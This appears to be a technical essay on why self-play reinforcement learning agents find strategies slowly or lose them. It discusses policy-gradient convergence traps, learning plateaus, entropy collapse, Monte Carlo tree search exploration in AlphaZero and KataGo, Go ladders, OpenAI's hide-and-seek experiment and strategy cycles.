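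Mei and Osband trace the trap to the worst action. As long as the policy sometimes takes it, the average reward stays below 0.9, so the action worth 0.9 keeps looking better than average. Because the policy takes that action most of the time, its score can rise faster than the best action's. Near this trap, the best action's score grows faster only once the best action is at least four times as likely as the worst. In a board game, an ordinary strategy could similarly gain because it looks good next to the agent's own blunders, while a better but rarer strategy falls behind. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), which calls the trap a "gravity well", points out that the best action's probability can fall for a time.

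Longer problems can be much worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct decision problems on which the number of updates can reach

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The exponent itself grows exponentially with that horizon, even though the gradients are exact and the starting policy is reasonable. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the intuition, that progress is slow when the best action's probability is close to zero. The number of options can matter too. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that in some problems, a softmax policy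 stays in a poor region for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. These are worst cases, and a particular game may be far kinder.

Real agents also lack exact gradients. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) studied agents that see only the rewards of the actions they sample. Plain softmax policy gradient still approaches the best action, with a probability of failure that shrinks towards zero. Natural policy gradient, a faster method that they describe as the prototype for PPO, has a positive probability of settling permanently on a worse action, because each time the agent samples an action, it becomes more likely to sample it again. They show that this trade-off between speed and reliability is general. A method with no outside information about which action is best cannot beat the slower method's rate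 without some risk of permanent failure.

PPO may not carry the same risk in a board game. In the algorithm analysed, all rewards are positive and nothing is subtracted from them, so every sampled action becomes more likely, including bad ones. PPO subtracts a value estimate and limits its updates. Still, the result makes it plausible that early luck could decide both whether and when a run finds a strategy.

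### Plateaus after the first strategy

Once a network has learned one way to win, a second may be harder to learn than it would have been from scratch. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues studied this in *Ray Interference* (2019), using a simple task with several situations, each with its own correct action. If $J$ is the probability of acting correctly in one situation, the agent's speed of learning there contains the factor $J(1-J)$. In supervised learning, where the agent sees the right answer every time, the factor is only $1-J$. The extra $J$ arises because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, so it rarely sees the reward for an action it rarely takes.

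That explains a slow start. The plateaus also need interference, meaning that an update which helps in one situation does harm in another because they share parameters. With two situations, let $u_i$ stand for the factor $J_i(1-J_i)$ in situation $i$. The learning equation for the first situation is then

$$\dot J_1 = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2.$$

The second term is the harm done by learning $J_2$. If $J_2$ is ahead early, it can push $J_1$ down until the agent has almost mastered the second situation. The interference then fades, but by then $J_1$ may be so low that the first term is tiny too. At $J_1$ = 0.01, the first term is about 640 times smaller than at $J_1$ = 0.5.

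Of the runs that started from low performance, 20% hit extremely flat plateaus. With eight situations, the agent tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the previous one. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues removed the interference by training separate networks, and also when a random policy generated the data. This is good evidence that interference and learning from the agent's own behavior both matter in this task.

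It is less certain that the same thing happens in a game with several win conditions. In the one-step problem, known as a bandit task, the agent can learn every correct action without losing another. In the lamp game, coins and lamps compete for the same turns, so giving up lamps is partly the right response to the rewards. 7 Wonders Duel is closer to the bandit task, since some deals favour science and others favour points, and a good player needs to handle both. Schaul and colleagues suspect that interference causes plateaus in some Atari games, but they stress that many complex tasks show none.

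### Falling entropy

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available moves. In a given position it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2 \pi(a),$$

measured in bits. An agent that chooses evenly between coins and lamps has an entropy of 1 bit per turn. At 90% coins the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08. Entropy normally falls during training because the agent is learning to prefer good moves, and some fall is a sign of progress.

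The side effect is severe for a long plan because the loss of probability repeats at every choice. The fall from 1 bit to 0.47 makes success with ten lamps about ten million times less likely, and at 0.08 bits the chance is one in $10^{20}$. The same fall lowers $p_0$ in the take-off formula and makes the agent less likely to recover from an early mistake. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) calls it "sub-optimal policy saturation" when a policy has put most of its probability on worse actions. Noisy updates can cause this, and the usual gradient estimate then needs a very large amount of experience to undo it.

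Average entropy is only a rough guide to whether an agent still tries different strategies. An agent that picks coins or lamps at random on its first turn and then sticks to its choice has an average entropy of 0.1 bits per turn. That is almost as low as the entropy of the agent that takes coins 99% of the time, yet this agent lights ten lamps in half of its games. An agent can also have high entropy because it varies moves that don't affect the result.

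Entropy also collapses in language models that train by self-play. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one language model both proposes coding problems and solves them. They trained versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and measured entropy from the probabilities of the words and symbols the models produced. Entropy fell in both versions, at different rates.

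Entropy fell more slowly in a 3-billion-parameter version that stopped updating the model in its role as proposer. Chae and colleagues suggest that updating both roles puts twice the pressure on the same model, a reasonable guess that this comparison alone cannot confirm. When the two roles trained together, entropy stayed higher for proposing problems than for solving them. Rewarding the proposer for problems that the solver got right about half the time made little difference to entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

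They also looked for signs that rare solutions were disappearing. The trained models solved more problems than the originals with only a few attempts, but the originals solved more with many attempts. We would expect this pattern if training had shifted probability from unusual solutions to familiar ones. But the difference at many attempts was not statistically significant, and the study covers only one system, whose two roles are quite unlike opponents in a board game. Its evidence that self-play can reduce entropy is much stronger than its evidence that the reduction made these models lose any strategies.

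## How tree search can pass over a winning move

A program that searches before each move can find a win it has never played. For short plans, this often removes the long wait for a first lucky success. For longer ones, whether the search finds the win depends on which moves it examines, and programs like AlphaZero examine only a small selection.

Older chess programs relied on minimax search, which in Plaat's account looks ahead as far as possible and tries every move, because a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search is designed to skip some moves. It worked much better than minimax in Go, where a player can have up to 362 options, but it may skip the winning move.

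### How the search divides its visits

At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest score under the rule

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value, for the player to move, of the positions the search has evaluated after move $a$. $P(a)$ is the move's prior, $n(a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that chose it, and $N$ is the total number of earlier simulations that chose a move from this position. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term, an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the search chooses the move and grows as it chooses others. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used this rule for AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and note that it makes the search favor moves with high priors at first and moves with high values in the long run.

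The rule implies a minimum wait for a move the search has not yet tried. With $n(a) = 0$, the bonus is $cP\sqrt{N}$. Let $d$ be how far the move's assumed value lies below the value of the best move so far. The best move has a bonus of its own, which is never negative, so the untried move can't come out ahead until

$$cP\sqrt{N} \ge d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \ge \left(\frac{d}{cP}\right)^2.$$

Halving the prior therefore quadruples the wait. The table uses $c$ = 1.5 and $d$ = 0.2, a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of winning.

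| Prior of the untried move | Minimum visits before the search tries it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7 |
| 1% | 180 |
| 0.5% | 710 |
| 0.1% | 18,000 |

These constants are only illustrative, and the actual wait is longer because the best move also gets a bonus. If the best move has a prior of 90% and has received every visit so far, a move with a 1% prior is first visited after about 330 visits instead of 180. With these constants, a move needs a prior of almost 0.5% to get even one of AlphaZero's 800 simulations.

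Silver and colleagues do not give the value of $c$ they used for AlphaGo Zero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, used 1.5. KataGo, another open Go program, uses 1.1 (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Raising $c$ from 1.5 to 5 would cut the minimum wait to about an eleventh, but it would spread the visits over more moves and make the search shallower. When Tian and colleagues compared values of 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in shortened training runs, 1.5 clearly produced the strongest play.

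The size of $d$ depends partly on the value the program assigns to a move it has not tried. AlphaGo Zero starts every move at 0, the value of an even game. If the player is well ahead and the best move is worth +0.6, then $d$ is 0.6 and the minimum wait is nine times as long as in the table. If the player is behind, $d$ is negative and untried moves are rated above the best one, so the search soon tries many of them. KataGo starts untried moves at the average value of the current position. Inside the tree it subtracts up to 0.2, and it subtracts more when the moves already tried account for more of the prior.

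### What a few visits can reveal

One visit returns only the network's estimate of the position right after the move. If this estimate is also 0.2 below the best move's value, the same reasoning gives a minimum of $(kd/(cP))^2$ total visits before the move receives its $k$-th visit. A move with a 1% prior gets at most two visits in 800 simulations, which is enough to evaluate only the position after the move and the position after one reply. If the move wins only because of what the player does two turns later, the search doesn't reach that point.

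Averaging can also hide a win for a while. Suppose that ten simulations have followed a move. Nine ended in positions worth −0.5, and one reached a forced win, worth +1. Minimax would count the move as winning, but Monte Carlo tree search gives it an average value of −0.35. The average rises as later simulations concentrate on the winning follow-up, but the search tries the move less often while its average is low.

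Search is most likely to find a win that is only a few turns away. In the lamp game, a position with four turns left for each player has only 256 possible continuations, so 800 simulations could in principle cover them all. A player with six lamps could find the win this way even if no earlier game had ended with ten lamps.

Success near the end of a plan could then spread backwards. Once the program has won a few games from six lamps, the value estimate for six lamps rises, and a search from four lamps has to look ahead only as far as six. Tian and colleagues expected something similar in Go. With an untrained network, the search gives useful guidance only in the last few moves, where it can use the actual score, and they thought training would gradually carry this knowledge towards the opening.

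They tested the idea by tracking how often the network's predicted moves matched those of an earlier, superhuman version of the program and those of human professionals. Agreement on opening moves lagged, but they attributed the lag to overfitting early in training. Agreement on middle-game and endgame moves improved at nearly the same rate, so they concluded that the backward trend was weak. Agreement with another player's moves is only an indirect measure of what a network has learned, especially in the opening, where several moves may be equally good. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that AlphaZero-style training always works neatly backward from the end of the game.

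The backward spread also needs games that reach the later positions, and an agent that mostly takes coins hardly ever plays one.

### How a neglected move loses its prior

Since the policy is trained towards the visit counts, a move that the search rarely visits becomes less likely to be visited next time. The move with a 1% prior got at most two visits out of 800, or 0.25%. If the network matched this target exactly, the move's new prior would be 0.25% and its minimum wait would rise to about 2,800 visits. The next search of 800 simulations would not try the move, so its training target would be zero and further updates would keep lowering its prior.

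A real network moves only part of the way towards each target, so the prior declines more slowly than this. What the network learns from similar positions may also slow the decline or reverse it, but the loop cannot reverse it without some outside influence. Wu points out that if all moves have the same value, the rule gives them visits roughly in proportion to their priors. A winning move therefore gains nothing from the search until the value estimates start to favour it.

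The value estimates can also steer the search away from a win. Suppose a player with five lamps and no coins faces an opponent with five coins, and each has five turns left. Lighting five more lamps wins for certain. An agent that takes coins 90% of the time almost never does this, so an accurate estimate of its expected result from this position is close to −1, although the position is worth +1 under best play. When a search from the opening reaches this position, it gets that low estimate, and later simulations go elsewhere.

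If a game reached the position, a search starting there might find the win and begin to correct the value estimate. But the program trains that estimate only on positions that occur in games, not on positions it only examines during search.

An untrained network's errors can also help. The network may happen to overrate an unfinished plan and lead the search towards it, so that the program plays some games that show whether the plan works. Such luck is another reason two similar runs could discover the same strategy at different times.

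### Noise, sampling and forced visits

AlphaGo Zero's main protection against the loop is random noise. At the start of each search, it replaces the priors at the root, the position in which the program has to choose its move, with

$$P(a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the network's own probability for the move. The numbers $\eta_a$ are random and add up to one. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with its parameter set to 0.03, which makes most of them almost zero and a few of them large. AlphaZero uses the same kind of noise, which Silver and colleagues scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

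The noise helps the search find single moves that the policy has overlooked. With AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move, $c$ = 1.5 and $d$ = 0.2, a move with a negligible prior on an empty Go board would get enough noise for the search to try it in at most about 5% of searches. Different moves benefit each time, so over thousands of games the search tries all the opening moves. If one of them is a good move that the policy has overlooked, and its benefit is immediately visible, training should find it fairly soon.

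A plan that needs several unlikely moves is much harder to find, because the noise applies only at the root and the search relies on the network's priors inside the tree. A follow-up with a 1% prior isn't tried until the move before it has at least 180 visits. If noise gets the plan's first move only 100 visits, the search evaluates that move without having looked at the follow-up that would justify it.

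The program could still play the whole plan by accident. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks each move at random in proportion to its visits. Even if noise gave the right move 10 of 1,600 visits on each of six turns, the program would play all six moves only about once in 17 trillion games. After move 30, which is early in a game that typically lasts for hundreds of moves, AlphaGo Zero always plays the most visited move, so a few extra visits no longer affect its choice.

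Noise can help an agent learn a long plan gradually if each step raises the value estimate on its own. The individual steps of the lamp strategy don't raise the estimate for an agent that rarely finishes it. Training games that start partway through the plan would help more, because the agent has fewer unlikely moves left to play.

The scientific victory in 7 Wonders Duel probably lies between these cases. A player there has far fewer options per turn than in Go, so ZeusAI's search probably tried some green cards. Poor value estimates for incomplete sets are therefore a more likely obstacle than low priors, although Paolini and colleagues report neither for early training.

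KataGo deals with a different weakness of root noise. Wu noticed in informal tests that a good move could attract a first visit through noise, get a bad evaluation and never receive another visit. KataGo therefore guarantees every root move that has had at least one visit a minimum of

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P\,N}$$

visits, where $P$ is the prior after adding noise. For a move with a noisy prior of 5%, the minimum after 600 simulations is about eight. If the move's first evaluation were 1.0 below the best move, the ordinary rule with KataGo's constant would give it no second visit in those 600 simulations.

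Most moves that get visits through noise are bad, and training on the extra visits would teach the policy to play them. KataGo therefore subtracts forced visits from the training target, except those the ordinary rule would have chosen anyway because the move turned out well. It then removes any move left with a single visit. This keeps exploration from distorting the policy, but a move gets no weight in the target until the search finds some merit in it. Eight visits can correct an initial estimate that was too low, but they are too few to reveal a benefit that appears only after a dozen precise moves.

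KataGo also gives up some exploration to save computation. It runs a full search, with noise, on a random quarter of turns. On the others, it runs a much shorter search without noise and does not train on the search's output. This lets it play more games, which helps the value estimate because each game gives only one result. But if a plan needs noise on six particular turns, all six get a full search in only one game out of 4,096.

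With Wu's changes, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo's final model using about one-fiftieth of the computation, and his comparison runs show that each of the main techniques helped. These results measure overall playing strength, so they are weak evidence that forced visits uncover long plans.

A simpler protection is to give every move a minimum probability. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) does this in QZero, a Go program that trains without search. Each move keeps a probability of at least 0.003%, and training also rewards the policy for keeping its entropy high. After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached 5 dan on an online Go platform. The minimum keeps the probability of a useful move from vanishing, but if six useful moves in a row each have a probability of 0.003%, the chance of playing all six is negligible.

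### Ladders in Go

The ladder in Go is a well-known example of a tactic that people learn early and self-play programs learned late. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the group with only one such point. The defender extends the group to escape, the attacker again reduces it to one empty point, and the chase runs diagonally across the board. If the chase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole group. If one of the defender's stones is in the way, the group usually escapes and the attacker's position is full of weaknesses.

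A ladder can take dozens of moves, but almost all of them are forced. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains that beginners soon learn to extend the repeating pattern in their heads to see whether a ladder will work.

AlphaGo Zero learned in a different order. Three hours into a three-day training run of 4.9 million games, it was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of influence, territory and keeping groups of stones alive. After 36 hours, it outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Silver and colleagues write that it understood ladders only "much later in training", which surprised them. They don't say exactly when, or measure how well it handled ladders, so their remark shows little more than the order in which it learned.

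Tian and colleagues then tested the network on 100 positions throughout a training run of about 20 million games. Each was the decisive position from a game containing a ladder that an earlier version of their program had played on a public Go server. The error rate fluctuated a great deal. It generally fell while the learning rate (the size of the training updates) stayed fixed, rose after each cut, and then fell again. Raising the simulations per move from 1,600 to 6,400 generally reduced the errors, but some remained even late in training.

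The test positions came from the program's own games and were meant to be difficult, so the error rates do not measure how often it would misplay an ordinary ladder. Despite this weakness, the earlier version won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. In some of those games its predicted chance of winning dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

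Part of the difficulty may come from how a search distributes its visits along a long sequence of moves. Suppose that at each position in a ladder, a fixed share of the simulations that continue from there follow the correct next move. Each simulation adds one new position to the tree, so the number of visits shrinks with every move. Under these assumptions, the search would reach the following depths.

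| Share that follow the correct move | Depth with 1,600 simulations | Depth with 6,400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 moves | 32 moves |
| 90% | 48 moves | 61 moves |
| 95% | 85 moves | 112 moves |

Quadrupling the search adds fewer moves than raising the share from 80% to 90%. A program can therefore follow a long ladder to its end only when its policy already strongly prefers the right moves, and it has to learn that preference from searches that stop too early. The calculation is rough, since changes in the value estimates along the way would redirect some visits, but it fits the finding that more simulations helped without eliminating the errors.

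Tian and colleagues suspect a different cause. Their program uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, while the outcome of a ladder often depends on a stone far from where it starts. They think such a network is poorly suited to the general pattern and memorizes particular cases instead, but they do not test this with another type of network. Both causes could be at work, and neither is quite the problem that the scientific victory posed for ZeusAI. Ladders come up often in Go, and misjudging one can lose many stones, so the games contain plenty of information about them. Late learning alone therefore does not prove that successes were rare.

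These results describe programs from 2017 to 2019. One possible remedy is to work out each ladder with ordinary code and give the network the answer. AlphaGo Zero had no such help, because its only input was the stones on the board, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo used a few hand-engineered features, according to DeepMind (2017). KataGo reintroduced some game-specific inputs, and Wu found that they still significantly improved learning. KataGo's network also combines information from the whole board at several points in its computation. Wu introduced this to handle distant interactions in general, and it should help the network account for a faraway stone that decides a ladder.

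The broader problem remains after those changes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists ELF OpenGo's ladder errors among the known imperfections of programs trained this way, along with the later success of specially trained opponents against KataGo. It also notes that programs like AlphaZero have not solved some notoriously difficult Go problems. For smaller problems, an exact solver can establish the correct answer, so researchers can check a program's answers without relying on another network's estimate.

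## How opponents bring strategies out and hold them back

In the version of the lamp game where a player can spend a turn blowing out one of the other's lamps, losing one lamp makes the full set impossible because there are only ten turns. An opponent who takes nine coins and blows out one lamp beats the lamp player nine coins to none.

The ten-lamp plan wins with probability $1-b$ against a coin-taker who blows out a lamp in a fraction $b$ of games. Taking ten coins instead wins half the time, on the dice roll, so the lamp plan is better only while $b$ is below one half. In self-play, $b$ depends on the agent's own current policy, so the lamp plan's value can rise or fall during training even though the rules stay the same.

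### Pressure, defence and shared ignorance

Blowing out lamps becomes valuable only once somebody lights them. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call such a change in a policy's relative value a "challenge". An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that the learners create for one another. In an autocurriculum, an agent tries new things without any special incentive to explore, because it keeps choosing whatever looks best and its opponents keep changing what that is.

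In the drone races in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), a trained drone reached 9.9 metres per second against a competitive opponent, but only 8.7 once the opponent had crashed. In one race, the leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. Blocking like this is useful only when a rival is close, so an agent that trained alone would have no reason to learn it.

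An agent can also know a plan but rarely complete it against a strong opponent. In the card game Gin Rummy, players try to arrange their cards into matching groups. A player can "knock" to end the hand with a few unmatched cards, or hold out for "gin", with none, which scores the most. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) trained agents with a reward that favoured gin. The agents reached gin in 22% of games against random play, but in less than 1% against a strong rule-based expert, even when the reward for gin was three times the reward for a knock.

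The expert knocks as soon as it can, which leaves its opponent little time for a slower plan like gin, even though it does nothing specifically to block gin. When Kelidari and colleagues changed the expert to hold out for gin itself, the expert's win rate against their best earlier agent dropped from 70% to 15%. A low victory share can therefore mean that an agent has never learned a plan, or that its opponents give it no chance to use one it knows well.

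Self-play makes these two cases hard to tell apart because two copies of an agent have the same gaps in their knowledge. If neither copy lights lamps, neither loses a game for lack of a defense against them. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play opponents as sharing "similar strategic tendencies" and adds a fixed group of different opponents for this reason.

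Early in self-play training, even a clumsy attempt at a strategy can succeed because the opponent has not learned to defend against it. In 7 Wonders Duel, an opponent that does not recognise four different scientific symbols as a threat has no reason to start taking the green cards its rival needs. ZeusAI's search could still detect a win on the next turn, but by then it may be too late to defend. The first scientific victories were therefore probably easier to complete than later ones, although the agent also had little reason to attempt them.

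### OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

The best-known case of opponents leading each other to new strategies is a simulated game of hide-and-seek. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used PPO and self-play to train teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019).

At each step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. An episode (one game) lasts 240 steps. The first 40% is a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward for hiding or seeking. Agents lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area.

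The area contains randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes (at least three of them elongated), and two movable ramps. Agents can grab the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, though they get no direct reward for doing so. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Six phases of play followed.

| Phase | What the agents learned | Approximate episodes since the start |
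|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders enclose themselves with boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
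| Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes as well before building | After box surfing |

Each new strategy counters the one before it. While hiders only run away, a seeker gains little from moving a ramp, because it can chase them on foot. Ramps become useful when hiders build forts. Once hiders lock the ramps, seekers benefit from finding another way over the wall, which they would not need if they had a free ramp.

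The waits between phases vary widely. Ramp use appeared 75 million episodes after fort building, but ramp defence took only another 10 million. This is probably because hiders lose many games once seekers use ramps regularly, so any action that keeps a ramp away helps them immediately. But a seeker gains nothing from moving a ramp until the ramp is against the fort and the seeker has climbed it.

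The agents receive a reward at every step after the preparation phase, so the reward is not sparse in the usual sense. Baker and colleagues still describe tool use as a hard exploration problem, because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward. The experiment is good evidence that a strategy can be hard to find even in a game with constant feedback.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, and they were surprised when box surfing emerged. Agents can push themselves along even when they are not standing on the ground, so an agent on top of a box can grab the box and move it. Box surfing took about 270 million more episodes to appear, over twice as long as all the training before it. Anyone who had stopped the run at 300 million episodes would have had good reason to believe that the agents had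 run out of strategies. Baker and colleagues now think that six is probably the limit for this environment, but they were wrong when they made the same kind of judgement about ramp defence.

The episode counts are approximate. The same paper reports that the default model took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach ramp defence, about 20% more than the 110 million in the phase-by-phase account. Baker and colleagues do not explain the difference. The phases have no exact starting thresholds, so a stricter definition of ramp defence could explain the higher figure. Their plots show all three independent runs, so the order of the phases is better supported than the timing of any one phase.

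### What the phases depended on

The agents did not reach the later phases when training batches were too small. By default, each update used a batch of 64,000 short chunks of play. Halving this to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes needed for ramp defence, but training never converged with 16,000 or 8,000. Noise is a plausible cause, because a small batch contains few successes with a rare strategy, and chance results elsewhere in the batch can easily outweigh them.

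During training, the value estimate used the full state of the game, including objects that the agents could not see. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what each agent saw, the run did not get past ramp use with the same amount of computation. Sharing one policy between all agents mattered less, since agents with separate policies also went through all six stages but needed more experience.

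Another set of runs reduced the variety of the environment.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
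| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In some of the two-stage runs, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps strategies emerge, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. As long as the random walls remained, fixing the team size and the boxes did not reduce the number of stages. Removing the walls did, but walls are also building material, because a hider can complete a fort with two boxes and a wall. These runs therefore don't show whether the benefit came from variety or from having walls. The first four stages still emerged in a simpler environment with one permanent room, where only the doors moved.

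Hiders also took longer to discover a strategy when it was harder to carry out. In one variant, they could eat food while they were hidden, and new food kept appearing in a central square. To eat safely, they needed a fort around the whole square. When the square's sides were one-sixth as long as those of the play area, they learned to build one after 15 billion samples of play. At one-fifth, they needed 45 billion. At one-quarter, they never learned to, and instead ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

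Baker and colleagues also compared self-play with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. Its results depended on how the researchers defined a state. When a state consisted only of the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around a lot and often pushed the boxes. Adding the boxes' rotation and velocity, or including everything the agents could observe, sharply reduced movement, particularly of the boxes. Random network distillation, a related method designed for complex observations, did slightly better than counting when the state included everything the agents could observe.

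Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that count-based exploration needs a person to pick out the interesting features, while competition does not. That is fair for this comparison, but movement is a crude measure of useful behaviour. People also designed much of hide-and-seek, including its boxes, ramps, locks and preparation phase. Baker and colleagues report that details such as the minimum number of elongated boxes could drastically change how much experience the agents needed.

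### Tracking the phases and testing the skills

To track the phases of strategy, Baker and colleagues recorded the greatest distance that any box or ramp moved during preparation and over the whole game. They also counted how many objects of each type were locked at the end of each period. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked more boxes during preparation. When ramp use emerged, ramps moved more after preparation. Box surfing only slightly increased box movement after preparation, and surf defence increased the number of boxes locked during preparation.

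The reward could not have replaced these statistics, because in a zero-sum game a flat reward can mean that both teams are improving at the same rate or that neither is improving. A team's reward can also fall while the team improves. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often lacked the time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

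Ratings such as Elo and TrueSkill can show whether an agent is improving relative to its earlier versions, but Baker and colleagues point out that these ratings do not show whether it has learned something new or become better at something it could already do. Their own statistics are also limited, because the distance a ramp moved does not reveal whether it went towards the fort or away from it. Designing useful measures becomes harder and takes more resources as games grow more complex. A researcher who had never thought of box surfing would probably not have seen a slight rise in box movement as important.

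They therefore proposed to test the agents on other tasks, and created five:

- **Object counting:** watch six boxes disappear behind a wall, then report how many went to each side.
- **Lock and return:** find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point.
- **Sequential lock:** work out the order in which four boxes must be locked.
- **Construction from blueprint:** place boxes on marked sites.
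- **Shelter construction:** build a shelter around a cylinder.

Agents first trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better on lock and return, sequential lock and construction from blueprint than agents trained from scratch or with count-based exploration. On object counting, they did slightly worse than the count-based agents. On shelter construction, they reached the same final reward as agents trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly, even though this looks like the task closest to fort building. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are too entangled with the original game to reuse easily, but they do not test this directly.

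When the tests were repeated with agents from each of the six phases, performance on lock and return improved steadily, and agents from the last phase did 20% better than those from the first. Agents from the first phase were very good at object counting, but later ones lost this ability. Performance on the construction tasks had little relation to the phases, and agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as the rest. Transfer tests may provide some information about general abilities such as memory, but here they would have been a poor way to detect that the agents had learned to build forts or use ramps.

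### Strategies that disappear and return

In hide-and-seek, each defence seems to build on what the agents already know. Training can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each switch helps it beat its current opponent, but it ends up where it started. Leibo and colleagues call this an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail".

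An agent can also get worse by forgetting. In the version of the lamp game where lamps can be blown out, a cautious agent can take coins unless it sees a lamp, which it then blows out. This habit does not hurt its results against coin players. But once lamps have vanished from self-play, no game rewards the habit, and updates made for other positions can weaken it until an agent that lights lamps would win again.

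Researchers can see such a loss in a win-rate matrix, which records how often each checkpoint beats each of the others. The table shows four checkpoints from an imaginary training run, in the order they were saved. Each entry is the row checkpoint's win rate against the column checkpoint.

| | Coins | Lamps | Cautious | Coins again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Lamps | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
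| Cautious | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Coins again | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In a run that improves steadily, every checkpoint beats the older ones, to the left of the diagonal, and loses to the newer ones, to the right. Here, the newest checkpoint loses every game to the second-oldest. A checkpoint's average win rate doesn't fully show this pattern. The lamp player and the cautious player each win 67% of their games against the other three checkpoints, but the cautious player wins every game between the two.

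In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) built matrices like this from 100 checkpoints per training method. Their game was ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which players remembered the last three rounds. An agent that always played against its current self learned to beat its most recent version, but it alternated between winning and losing against its older versions.

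An agent that played opponents drawn evenly from its whole history improved almost steadily. When Hernandez and colleagues drew opponents only from the more recent half, the agent beat opponents from that half but lost to slightly older ones. Each method was run only once, with 30 games for each pair of checkpoints, so the win rate for any one pair can be off by about 18 percentage points. The broad patterns are more reliable, but they may not hold in other games, because this one strongly encourages cycles.

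Dropping a strategy doesn't always make an agent weaker. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, standard corner sequences from human Go, and later dropped some of them for new variations. The chess openings AlphaZero played most often also changed during training, presumably because it had found better ones.

The reason is less clear in the fighting game studied in *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026). One special attack requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then release it while moving forward or back. Three of the six possible actions hold the button and two complete the move, so a random player succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{15} \times 1/3$, or about 0.001%. Of the four training methods tested, only one learned to use the attack, and it soon stopped using it.

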